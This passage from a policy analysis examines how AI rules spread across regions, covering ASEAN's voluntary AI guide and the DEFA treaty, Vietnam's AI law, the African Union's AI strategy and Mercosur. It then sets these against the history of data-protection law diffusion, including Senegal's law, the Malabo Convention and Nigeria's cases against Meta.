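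Reuters reported in July 2023 that EU officials had promoted the bloc's approach to AI rules in talks with at least ten Asian governments, including that of the Philippines, and had met a lukewarm response. A Philippine House bill from March 2023 had already proposed an AI development authority, and later bills covered workers, deepfakes and citizens' rights. All of them lapsed when the 19th Congress ended in June 2025, because pending bills do not carry over to the next Congress. At the start of the 20th Congress, Senator Pia Cayetano filed a new bill to regulate AI. Adding up Philippine bills across several years will therefore count some proposals more than once.

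The Philippines was also unusually explicit about planning to influence its region. In January 2024 the Speaker of the House, Martin Romualdez, said that the country would propose a legal framework for ASEAN, based on its own draft legislation, when it chaired the organisation in 2026. The Philippine Congress had still not passed that legislation when the country took the chair.

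## The regional record: the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur

The Philippines presided over a regional agreement in 2026, but not the AI framework that the Speaker had proposed. On 14 November, ASEAN's members met in Manila and signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding treaty on digital trade that also covers AI. Vietnam had passed its AI law eleven months earlier, but there is little evidence in the negotiating record that this law moved the region towards binding rules.

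Singapore, which has no general AI statute, has had the most visible influence on ASEAN's AI texts. Africa's regional strategy came before the main national bills, but its recommendations to governments do not include an AI Act. Mercosur has no regional AI text of comparable weight.

### ASEAN's guide and its Singaporean source

ASEAN's digital ministers released the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It is a voluntary handbook for companies that design or use AI. Its seven principles include transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and most of the text is practical advice on following them. Under the guide, a company should make particular people responsible for each system, decide how much human control it needs, manage its data and testing, and communicate with the people it affects.

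These four steps come from the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore's government first issued in 2019. The Guide also keeps Singapore's terms for human control. A "human in the loop" makes each decision with the system's help, and a "human over the loop" supervises and can step in. "Human out of the loop" means the system acts alone. The company chooses a level based on how likely and how serious any harm would be. A shop could let software recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital should have a doctor confirm a diagnosis.

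Singapore also led the drafting, which, together with the dates and the distinctive wording, suggests that it was the source of the text. Companies had input too. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft to Meta, IBM and Google, among others, and that the draft, unlike the EU's draft AI Act, had no category of unacceptable risk.

In January 2025 the ministers added a supplement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Its recommendations cover nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and ways of showing where content came from. Singapore had used the same nine areas in its generative-AI framework the year before.

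It probably helped Singapore that its framework was voluntary. Other ASEAN members could agree to a regional version without changing their laws, whereas a regional version of Vietnam's statute would require most of them to write an AI law of their own.

ASEAN's work on AI safety has also been voluntary. In October 2025 its leaders backed a network, proposed by Malaysia, for members to share AI safety research and expertise. A cooperation text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications bases safe and trustworthy AI on the Guide, its supplement, ASEAN's Digital Masterplan 2030, a UN resolution and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, none of which binds a company. The text also supports discussion of "country-specific" AI strategies and regulatory frameworks, so the governments behind it evidently expected national rules to differ. ASEAN's defence ministers issued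 a separate joint statement on AI cooperation in February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

### What DEFA requires on AI

DEFA is the only ASEAN text on AI that could create legal duties. ASEAN's negotiating framework (2023) set out the principles for the talks and the areas they might cover, and negotiations began that September. The table compares the talks with Vietnam's legislation.

| Date | ASEAN | Vietnam |
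|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | DEFA talks open | |
| February 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | |
| January 2025 | Supplement on generative AI | |
| June 2025 | | Law on Digital Technology Industry, with a chapter on AI |
| 24 October 2025 | Ministers announce the "substantial conclusion" of DEFA | |
| 10 December 2025 | | National Assembly passes the AI law |
| 1 March 2026 | | AI law takes effect |
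| 29 May 2026 | Officials settle the last DEFA issues | |
| 14 November 2026 | Members sign DEFA | |
| Mid-May 2027 | DEFA due to take effect | |

*ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes the treaty as ASEAN's first stand-alone binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. The treaty takes effect 180 days after signing. Members that are ready can start an initiative and let others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would allow ASEAN to move faster than its slowest member. He suggested starting with digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents, and did not include AI among these early projects.

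JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), an analysis that Japan's trade promotion agency wrote in November 2025, describes the AI provisions of the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). The treaty is binding, but these provisions cover cooperation and the sharing of good practice and impose no binding obligations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had expected far more. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes DEFA as the first trade pact to require shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models in all ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN.

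JETRO's account is probably more accurate. JETRO published it after ministers had announced the outcome of the main talks, and the later official record fits it. When ASEAN (2026) reported the end of negotiations in May, it mentioned AI once, as an example of an emerging technology. The final AI article could still be firmer than JETRO expected. Whether ASEAN has a common AI rule depends on the wording of that article, not on the treaty's legal status.

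Many members were not ready to accept more, because a government without an AI strategy would struggle to promise common safeguards. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from the research institute ERIA, which advises the region's governments, urged negotiators to put AI commitments into DEFA but found that only six ASEAN members had an explicit AI strategy.

European companies also had an opportunity to promote the EU's rules when the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), whose members are European multinationals, suggested wording for the treaty in March 2025. The council's named models were the WTO's e-commerce talks and Asia-Pacific trade agreements, which exist mainly to remove trade barriers, rather than the AI Act. This one lobbying effort is contrary to what Bradford's theory would predict, although the companies may have thought a trade treaty was the wrong place for product regulation.

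### Has Vietnam's law moved ASEAN?

ASEAN (2025) announced the substantial conclusion of the talks after fourteen rounds led by Thailand. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law almost seven weeks later. The enacted law therefore could not have shaped most of the treaty, although Vietnam's negotiators presumably knew what their government was drafting.

Negotiators had another chance to strengthen the AI provisions between December 2025 and May 2026, while some issues remained open. ASEAN's statements do not identify those issues or the countries on each side, so Vietnam may have pressed for stronger provisions and failed. It may equally have preferred weak ones, since it had just written its own list of high-risk AI systems and would have had little reason to let ten other governments renegotiate it.

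The official statements on DEFA include nothing specific to Vietnam's law, such as the requirement to notify the ministry about medium-risk systems, and the May statement does not mention the law. A new AI bill in a neighbouring country would not by itself show Vietnamese influence. Malaysia's digital ministry, for example, was already preparing one in 2025, before Vietnam's assembly voted.

Vietnam's AI law does not appear to have changed ASEAN's voluntary approach. That could change once Vietnam has enforcement results to show its neighbours, but ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member without an AI law can block a common one. Singapore, where the voluntary model originated, chairs ASEAN in 2027.

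ASEAN may also have had some influence on Vietnam's law. *Pragmatic pluralism*, a Cambridge University study of regional AI documents (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), quotes the Guide's advice for "deployers" on avoiding discrimination. Vietnam's drafters could have met that term in an ASEAN document as easily as in the EU Act. DEFA might also constrain Vietnam in future, since JETRO expected it to include a rule against forced disclosure of source code. However, Vietnam's law already mostly complies, and JETRO notes that governments could invoke a national-security exception without dispute.

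### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. *What AU's New Continental AI Strategy Means for African Businesses* (Hecks, 2025) lists the strategy's five focus areas: benefiting from AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating. On governance, the strategy calls on members to apply and amend existing laws, look for gaps, and create enabling policies.

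The AU strategy has two phases. During 2025 and 2026, governments are to set up institutions, write national strategies, train people and raise money. From 2028, the focus shifts to carrying out projects. A parliament that passes a detailed AI Act during the first phase is doing well more than the AU asked for, so such a law would not by itself show that the AU strategy was working.

European influence on the AU predates the EU AI Act. In a 2018 document quoted by Turobov and colleagues, the AU asked the EU to share its experience with AI frameworks and help train African policymakers and regulators. In 2019, African ministers called for an expert group to develop a common African approach. The language the strategy shares with the EU Act may come partly from these contacts.

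In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) sees the strategy as a way for African governments to state shared priorities and coordinate positions before the final stages of international negotiations. She places it in a wider framework that includes the AU's data policy and its cybersecurity and data-protection convention. If its main use is to prepare for negotiations, the strategy could succeed at the United Nations without changing any national laws.

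Later continental work has also been more diplomatic than legislative. The AU's Peace and Security Council has discussed AI and wants a common African position on how it affects security. In Kigali in April 2025, dozens of governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI, which focuses on investment, skills and computing power. The AU has not opened an AI treaty for signature, and there is no sign of a finished model law for parliaments to copy.

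### What African governments have drafted since

African governments began making AI policy before the strategy and have done more since. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u identify Mauritius's 2018 strategy as the first national one in Africa and count more than a dozen national AI policies since. They report that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws, and they argue against copying the European model.

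| Date | Regional steps | National steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | Mauritius adopts an AI strategy |
| 2019 | AU ministers call for an expert group on AI | |
| 2023 | | Kenyan bill to license robotics and AI workers |
| July 2024 | Continental AI Strategy | |
| April 2025 | Africa Declaration on AI | |
| April 2026 | | South Africa publishes and withdraws a draft policy |
| June 2026 | | Draft laws pending in Kenya and Ethiopia; Libya launches a strategy |
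| July 2026 | Six West African countries adopt a shared framework | |
| November 2026 | | Zimbabwe approves a charter; Gabon reviews a draft strategy |

The AU strategy has more plausibly influenced national strategies than bills. Three recent national strategies cover 2026 to 2030, ending in the same year as the AU's. Libya announced 35 initiatives along with an ethics charter (Whitehead, 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*). Zimbabwe's cabinet has approved a charter of principles to guide its strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Gabon's strategy is still a draft.

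All three governments may have been following the AU's timetable, but 2030 is also the deadline for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and five years is an ordinary planning period. In Gabon, development partners reviewed the draft with officials, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). International agencies often advise several governments at once, which can make national strategies similar even if nobody consults the continental one.

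Among the bills, Kenya's 2026 Senate proposal resembles the EU Act. A bill influenced by the AU would more plausibly include categories from the AU strategy, such as harm to the environment. A preamble that cites the strategy would be weaker evidence of AU influence than a clause that uses those categories, because drafters can add a citation after deciding which law to model the bill on.

Smaller groups of countries may align sooner than the whole continent. In July 2026, six Francophone West African countries adopted a shared AI governance framework under an initiative led by Niyel, an advocacy organisation. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Niyel announced it alongside a UN meeting in Geneva. Six governments with a common language and similar legal systems can agree more easily than the AU's fifty-five members.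 It also matters who drafts such frameworks, since neither the AU nor any single government led the work on this one.

Africa's regional text came before any national AI law on the continent, so no such law could have shaped it. The text has probably encouraged governments to write strategies, but it has not visibly influenced the binding bills.

### Mercosur and the wider Latin American record

Mercosur has no counterpart to ASEAN's Guide or the AU's strategy. Its governments have a joint digital agenda, but the concrete results concern trade and everyday services, such as mutual recognition of digital signatures, lower roaming charges and rules for electronic commerce. Mercosur's senior human-rights officials adopted a declaration of principles on AI in 2023. Its parliament, Parlasur, can recommend texts to the governments but cannot legislate.

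Political disagreement makes a common Mercosur text unlikely for now. Brazil's Senate has passed a demanding AI bill, while President Javier Milei's government has promoted Argentina to AI companies as a lightly regulated place to operate. Any agreement would have to be vague enough for both governments to accept. Brazil's bill is also of little use as a regional model until the Chamber of Deputies votes on it.

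Mercosur's members can turn to other organisations instead. Uruguay has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which is open to countries outside Europe. As of March 2026, no signatory had ratified it (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). If the convention takes effect and Uruguay ratifies it, Uruguay could have binding international duties on AI before Mercosur has agreed on any.

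Most of the region's common statements come from wider ministerial meetings. In October 2023, governments from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI at a meeting that Chile organised with the development bank CAF and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. A second meeting a year later produced the Montevideo Declaration and a work plan. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, which is separate from Parlasur, writes non-binding model laws for national legislatures, and its members have discussed one for AI.

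The Santiago declaration builds on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, although Peru had signed its AI law three months before the meeting and could in principle have been a model. The most recognisable borrowing in Peru's law is from the OECD. The law and the declaration resemble each other because both draw on ideas already circulating internationally. El Salvador's law and Peru's detailed regulation followed in 2025, and neither has had a traceable effect on a later regional declaration.

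Peru may have more influence through APEC, an economic forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes Vietnam. Even there, Peru appears partly as a learner. A 2024 APEC article, quoted by Turobov and colleagues, credits South Korea and other leading AI countries with helping Peru develop its strategies.

Mercosur has no regional AI framework from which an early national law could diverge, and there is no sign that the laws in Peru or El Salvador have created demand for one.

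### Why coming first proves little

Dates can mislead about whether one country's law influenced another's. Comparing only the dates of final laws would miss Thailand's borrowing from the EU's 2021 proposal. Officials from one ASEAN country may also see another's draft at a closed meeting long before either government publishes anything.

An earlier text may also have had no influence on a later one. The Commonwealth of Independent States' model law, for example, may not have influenced Kazakhstan's statute. And if Ethiopia adopted the EU's high-risk categories next year and the African Union did so a year later, Ethiopia might seem to have led the continent even though both had copied the EU.

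Dates are most useful for ruling out influence, as long as they include first drafts as well as final votes. Negotiating drafts of DEFA that mark each country's proposals would settle the question about Vietnam far better than a longer timeline.

### Can different rules work together?

Turobov and colleagues argue that governments do not need identical rules to avoid fragmentation. They collected 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the AU and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A large language model helped with the first sorting by theme. The researchers then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand, and mapped which organisations shared them. They linked an organisation to a theme only if its documents mentioned the theme at least eight times.

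All four organisations gave priority to the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education, work, gender equality and climate policy. The researchers conclude from this that the organisations agree on the problems and differ mainly in their tools. They call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different methods can achieve the same outcome. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC's documents favour supervised experiments, ASEAN's favour safeguards when a company deploys a system, and the G20's favour training data from many languages and cultures.

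If this is right, much of the worry about fragmentation is misplaced. A government negotiating with another would ask what protection the other country's law provides and accept a different method that provides as much, rather than demand a copy of its own law. The EU would have to explain its rules to Vietnam, just as Vietnam would to the EU. The researchers suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes and pilots, because all four organisations accept that AI systems can change after release and need continuing supervision.

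This is a good argument against making everyone adopt the EU Act. Accepting different methods could also save companies money. Suppose a lender in two countries must show that its credit model does not discriminate against women, through an audit in one country and a sandbox trial in the other. If both regulators accept the same measurements of error rates, the lender needs to do the main technical work only once.

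However, the study does not show that the different methods produce equal protection. Its evidence is what organisations wrote, not how systems performed after anyone followed their advice. It also treats texts with very different legal force as comparable. The researchers write that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, but the passage they quote is from the voluntary Guide and tells deployers what they "should" do. A company can ignore that advice without penalty, but not a binding duty with the same aim.

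Shared themes are also a weak measure of agreement on regulation, because two governments can both care about education and still require incompatible labels on a video. ASEAN's documents mention AI and technology regulation 14 times and regional cooperation 52 times, while the AU's mention regulation 21 times and digital transformation 66 times. The study also describes Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay as economies within APEC, though none is a member. The sample does not include Mercosur, and it ends before Vietnam, Kazakhstan or El Salvador passed AI laws.

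Data is the hardest case for the argument, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They find that APEC and the G20 favour moving data across borders, while the AU and ASEAN put more weight on national control, and they accept that no single policy could combine the two. They still call the approaches functionally equivalent because each suits its members' economic position. But if one country requires a company to keep data within its borders and another requires it to send the same data abroad for inspection, the company cannot obey both, even if it understands each government's reasons.

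Functional equivalence therefore reduces fragmentation only once a regulator is legally allowed to accept foreign evidence. Vietnam moves toward this by recognizing equivalent international documentation standards, but nothing obliges a regulator in Lima or Almaty to accept the results of a Vietnamese sandbox trial. Similar procedures make such recognition easier to negotiate.

Golpayegani and colleagues give a further reason for caution in an analysis published in October 2026. It covers 13 AI documents that international bodies issued between January 2018 and August 2025. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand, and the team ran topic-modelling software, which groups sentences by the words they share, on all 13. Experts then combined the results into 157 distinct concepts.

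The researchers found that institutions use the same terms, such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric", but attach different values and commitments to them. They warn that this ambiguity undermines mutual recognition. Two regulators could sign an agreement on "trustworthy AI" and later discover that one meant reliable software and the other meant respect for human rights. The researchers recommend shared definitions, technical standards and compatible frameworks. They share the Cambridge team's goal but doubt that similar language shows how close it is.

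None of the thirteen documents in their sample comes from the AU, ASEAN or Mercosur. Eight come from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, G20, UNESCO, UN and Council of Europe. The move in this sample from ethical principles to enforceable rules is therefore a European development, and it would be a mistake to assume that other regions are following the same path a few years behind.

### Other organisers of alignment

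Regional bodies also receive offers from larger powers. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and so as an alternative to aligning with Brussels or Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that Li promised to cooperate with ASEAN on applying AI across the economy and to support a joint Year of AI Cooperation in 2027.

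Other partners are making narrower arrangements. In November 2026 India and ASEAN committed to the ethical use of AI in disaster management, including early warnings, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). In 2024 ASEAN had agreed to work with the United States on compatible approaches to AI governance and had "noted" a Chinese governance initiative without adopting it. Turobov and colleagues describe this as a deliberate policy of dealing with every major power and giving none exclusivity.

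That policy is another obstacle for Vietnam. A binding ASEAN law would require members to choose one design, and choosing a European or Chinese one could look like taking sides. Voluntary guides and separate partnerships let them postpone the choice. A country in Africa or Latin America that hopes to lead its region faces similar competition from sponsors that can offer computing power and training as well as a legal text.

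Industry may produce common requirements before governments do. Magsaysay (2026) reports in *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* that Southeast Asian banking associations agreed in Manila in November 2026 to develop a shared baseline for AI governance in banks. Banks could write this baseline into their contracts with software suppliers, who would then have to meet it across the region whatever ASEAN decided. Suppliers would still have to check their lending software against Vietnam's high-risk list.

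## A completed precedent: how data-protection law spread

AI laws are too new to show how national rules and regional frameworks settle over time. Data-protection law, which governs how companies and governments collect and use information about people, has a much longer record, beginning with the first national statute in Sweden in 1973. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, counted 172 countries with such a law by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first law since 1973, and the average since 2020 is 5.4.

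Other counts are lower. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) probably uses a narrower definition, since it looks for comprehensive laws. It lists Malawi's law among the new ones of late 2024, although Greenleaf had already counted an earlier law there. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) found twelve newcomers in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws.

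### How closely the laws follow Europe

Many of these laws are older than the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. It replaced a 1995 EU directive that built on Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU.

Cottier and Greenleaf (2022), in *Data Protection*, compared the 35 African laws then in force on 38 features, grouping the features by the generation of European rules they came from. The African laws clearly match the features of the 1981 and 1995 European rules, such as a right to correct one's own data and an independent authority, but match newer features less closely. Recent laws, including Kenya's and Uganda's, often have stronger consent rules and a duty to report data breaches to the authority. Features peculiar to the GDPR, such as fines based on turnover, appear only sporadically. The study compared only the laws'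 wording, so it cannot show whether anyone applied the rules.

Even data-protection ideas from outside Europe tended to reach Africa through Europe. The duty to report data breaches began in California in 2003. According to Cottier and Greenleaf, it spread to seventeen African countries through European drafts and treaties.

### What an adequacy decision offers

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. If the European Commission finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, it can issue an adequacy decision, and companies can then send data there freely. Without one, they need another legal basis, often a set of standard contract clauses. A call centre in Mauritius would therefore find it easier to win a contract to handle complaints for a French retailer if Mauritius had an adequacy decision.

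Few countries in the Global South have obtained an EU adequacy decision. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, counted 16 decisions in January 2026, and only two of them, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. The Commission had published a draft decision for Brazil in September 2025, so the number may since have grown. Bhatti cites a study that found up to 14 per cent more digital trade in countries with adequacy decisions. Her think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, opposes the export of EU digital rules, and she calls the system coercive because countries such as Kenya and India adopted laws similar to the EU's without receiving a decision.

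Mauritius has pursued EU adequacy for two decades. It passed a data-protection law in 2004, amended it twice to bring it closer to the EU directive and replaced it in 2017. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* reports that the government still plans to create the conditions for an adequacy decision, as part of its effort to attract outsourcing work.

Scholars disagree about how much the prospect of an EU adequacy decision explains the spread. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) summarises Bradford's three reasons for copying the GDPR: freer data flows with the EU, multinationals' existing compliance, and the GDPR's reputation as a "gold standard". *African Approach(es) to Data Protection Law* (Abdulrauf, 2024) argues that pressure to qualify for adequacy is the only motive common to the whole continent. South Africa's law reform commission, for example,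 argued that a privacy law would secure the country's place in the international information market. *African Data Protection Laws* (Fidler, 2024) also finds that African states with stronger trade ties to Europe were more inclined to adopt European approaches.

Siegmann and Anderljung give more weight to the appeal of the European blueprint, which other governments had been copying since the 1980s, before adequacy existed. That appeal is hard to separate from the hope of an adequacy decision. When Greenleaf and Cottier surveyed Africa for *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (2020), 32 countries had data-protection laws, and the EU had found none of them adequate. Those governments may have been hoping for an adequacy decision, or may have wanted a respectable law regardless.

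The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decision. A Vietnamese company that sells a hiring tool in Germany must meet the Act's requirements in full, even if Vietnam's own law closely resembles it. The nearest provision allows assessment bodies outside the EU to certify systems under the Act if their country has an agreement with the EU for that purpose. Such an agreement could save exporters money, but it would concern the competence of the testers, and a government would not necessarily need an AI law to get one.

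### Senegal's law and the West African Act

In data protection, unlike in AI so far, an early national law visibly shaped a regional one. Senegal passed its data-protection law in 2008, drawing on a French law of 1978 and the EU directive. Cottier and Greenleaf trace its influence to the Supplementary Act that the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted in 2010, and from that act to the African Union's convention.

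Neighbouring countries also copied from one another. Senegal's law allows organisations to link data files only if doing so neither discriminates nor reduces people's rights. Cottier and Greenleaf found the same sentence in the laws of Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo, Gabon, Guinea and Mauritania. Abdulrauf reports that Guinea, Mali, Niger and Togo copied provisions directly from the ECOWAS Act, and that Congo's drafters relied heavily on Togo's law. Copying was easy because French is or has been a working language of government in all these countries.

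Senegal had real influence, but it mostly passed on European rules. A researcher who compared Togo's law only with the GDPR's predecessor would find a match and might miss the two African texts in between.

The ECOWAS Act binds member states. Eleven of the fifteen members had data-protection laws by 2020, but the other four, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone, still had none in 2022. Not all of these laws were responses to the Act, since Senegal's came before it. In *RECs*, a study of Africa's regional economic communities, King'ori (2024) writes that ECOWAS has struggled to enforce its acts, although its court can hear cases against members that violate them.

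Other regional groups produced their own texts. An EU-funded project run by the International Telecommunication Union helped draft voluntary model laws for southern and central Africa, while East African governments agreed a looser framework. King'ori concludes that this choice of templates contributed to fragmentation. For example, the ECOWAS Act prohibits direct marketing without consent, the southern and central African models only let people object to it, and the East African framework does not mention it.

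### The Malabo Convention

The African Union started work on a continental treaty in 2009 and adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The Malabo Convention covers cybersecurity and electronic transactions as well as personal data. It needed fifteen ratifications and had only about a third of them by April 2020. Mauritania was the fifteenth state to ratify, and the convention took effect on 8 June 2023, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*. Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia were among the larger states that had still not joined. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) argues that ratification by only 15 of the AU's 55 members limited the treaty's credibility.

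By then, 35 African countries had data-protection laws by Fidler's count, or 36 by Abdulrauf's. Ratifying the convention and passing a law were largely unrelated. In Cottier and Greenleaf's lists for 2022, 11 of the 13 states that had ratified the convention had a national law, but so did 24 countries that had not ratified it.

The Malabo Convention's text was available from 2014, but the evidence suggests that drafters usually relied on other models. Bhatti notes that Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR for its 2019 law. The convention does not define biometric data, such as fingerprints, and King'ori found that Mauritius and Zambia took their definition from the GDPR. Where West African laws resemble the convention, the most likely reason is that they drew on the ECOWAS Act, which came before the convention and seems to have inspired it. Morocco and Tunisia joined Europe's Convention 108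 without ratifying the Malabo Convention.

Fidler explains the support that Malabo did attract differently. A country that ignored European norms on data protection risked losing business, but it risked much less on cybersecurity, so governments could use the convention to claim ownership of the rules. Countries with a French colonial past, which Fidler treats as more vulnerable to outside pressure, made up 47 per cent of the signatories but 36 per cent of all African countries. Colonial history is a crude measure of vulnerability, but trade with Europe, which helps to explain who passed a data-protection law, did not distinguish the convention's signatories from the rest.

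The African Union now plans to revise the convention, which has no supervisory body like the European Data Protection Board and no common mechanism for data transfers between members.

Southeast Asian countries coordinated without a binding regional treaty. ASEAN's ministers adopted a Framework on Personal Data Protection in 2016, a short list of principles that creates no legal obligations. Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines already had data-protection laws. Thailand followed in 2019 and Indonesia in 2022, with laws that draw more on the GDPR than on the framework. In 2021 ASEAN published model contract clauses that companies can use to send data between members with different laws. The clauses did not make national laws more alike, but companies could use them two years before the Malabo Convention took effect.

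### Authorities that came late

In April 2020, 32 African countries had data-protection laws, and the continent's network of data-protection authorities had eleven members. Membership was voluntary, so more authorities may have existed, but many countries clearly had a law and nobody to enforce it. Mauritania took more than five years to set up its authority. Madagascar passed its law in 2014 and established its authority in 2022. Seychelles never put its 2002 law into effect and replaced it in 2023.

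Some governments avoided the gap. Nigeria created a data-protection bureau before it had a statute, and Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Rwanda gave the work to existing communications or cybersecurity regulators. That is quicker, but Abdulrauf points out that it departs from the international norm of an independent authority. Independence matters most when the government misuses data.

Latin America's record on data-protection authorities is just as uneven. Argentina, which legislated in 2000, and Uruguay, which legislated in 2008, each had an authority within about a year. Ecuador legislated in 2021 but had no superintendent until 2024, and IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* still lists its agency among the new authorities. Chile's 1999 law created no authority, and Congress provided for one only in 2024. Mexico abolished its independent institute in 2025 and moved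 its work to a government ministry.

The first sanctions were often small. Brazil's authority imposed its first fine, of 14,400 reais (about US$3,000), in July 2023. Kenya's authority has issued many decisions against digital lenders, some of them repeat offenders.

### Nigeria's cases against Meta

Nigeria attempted something much larger. Several of its regulators, and a private claimant, have taken on Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

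| Who acted | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer regulator, July 2024 | $220 million | Tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025; settlement talks in September 2026 |
| Data-protection commission, February 2025 | $32.8 million | Commission dropped the fine in October 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira | Court struck down the penalty in June 2026 |
| Private claimant | $100,000 | Judge ruled against Meta in September 2026 |

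The biggest privacy penalty, a $220m fine on Meta, came from a consumer regulator, Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC). By its own account, the FCCPC investigated for 38 months with the country's data-protection commission (FCCPC, 2025). The tribunal confirmed that consumer law gave the FCCPC power over privacy practices. Meta may still pay less, since *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement.

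The data-protection commission did worse on its own. After a 17-month investigation, it ordered Meta to get express consent for targeted advertising, stop sending data abroad without approval, and pay $32.8 million, or about 55 cents for each of the 60 million Nigerians affected. Meta sued and threatened to shut down its services in Nigeria.

Settlement papers obtained by the newspaper Premium Times show that the commission set aside all its orders and gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters, according to allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, paid the commission's legal fees and promised its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards. The law already required most of what Meta promised. A spokesperson for the commission defended the deal as a way to correct breaches without relying on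 fines. The commission has since launched a data-protection scheme with Meta's support, according to Telecompaper's *Nigerian Data Protection Commission starts scheme to check Meta privacy safeguarding*.

A court later gave users some of what the commission had conceded. The Lagos judge held that Meta's contract with its users is not a legal basis for profiling them for advertisements, and allowed the company eight weeks to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The $100,000 award was tiny compared with the abandoned fine, but the ruling directly addressed consent, which the settlement had left vague.

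According to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*, the court voided the advertising penalty because the regulator had exceeded its statutory powers and denied the company a fair hearing. Any new AI regulator should note these reasons, although this was not a data-protection case. Peru's AI regulation could face the same objection that it exceeds statutory powers.

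### How much carries over to AI law

Okolo and Raji see the AI Act gaining influence abroad much as the GDPR did. The delay between passing a law and enforcing it seems likely to recur, and it may do more harm with AI. A data-protection authority can start with privacy notices and complaints, but an AI authority may need staff who can test a model. If the AI authority takes five years to open, companies will have replaced the systems its founding law was meant to cover.

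AI law could also spread the way data-protection law did in West Africa. Senegal had influence because it belonged to a small group with a binding instrument, a shared legal language and outside help with drafting. Peru's closest equivalent is the Andean Community. Vietnam belongs to ASEAN, which is not such a group, and no full member of Mercosur has passed an AI law for the others to copy.

African and Southeast Asian countries had begun passing data-protection laws before their regional bodies agreed on anything, so the regional drafters could work from national models. With AI, by contrast, the regional guidance came first, and governments that are satisfied with it may never write a later text that an early law could influence.

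Most of the principles in African data-protection laws come from European rules dating from 1981 or 1995, so a drafter in 2010 could also see how they had worked. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no such record. Even copies of the older data rules have gone out of date. Some African countries still have laws based on the 1995 directive, which the EU has repealed, and the EU is now considering changes to the GDPR as well.

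Copying is also less likely to make AI laws uniform. Data-protection duties apply to almost everyone who holds personal data, so a country that adopts the principles has adopted most of the law. The main duties in an AI law depend on which uses count as high-risk, and Vietnam's list shows how much countries can differ on this.

The most serious weakness in the analogy is that the AI Act offers countries no reward for copying it. If African governments copied European data-protection law in the hope of freer data flows, they have less reason to copy the AI Act. If they were drawn by the reputation of European law, they may copy it anyway. Fidler's contrast with cybersecurity suggests that governments write more of their own rules when they have no market access to lose. AI law looks closer to cybersecurity in this respect, because a country's exporters can comply with the EU Act whatever their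 own parliament does.

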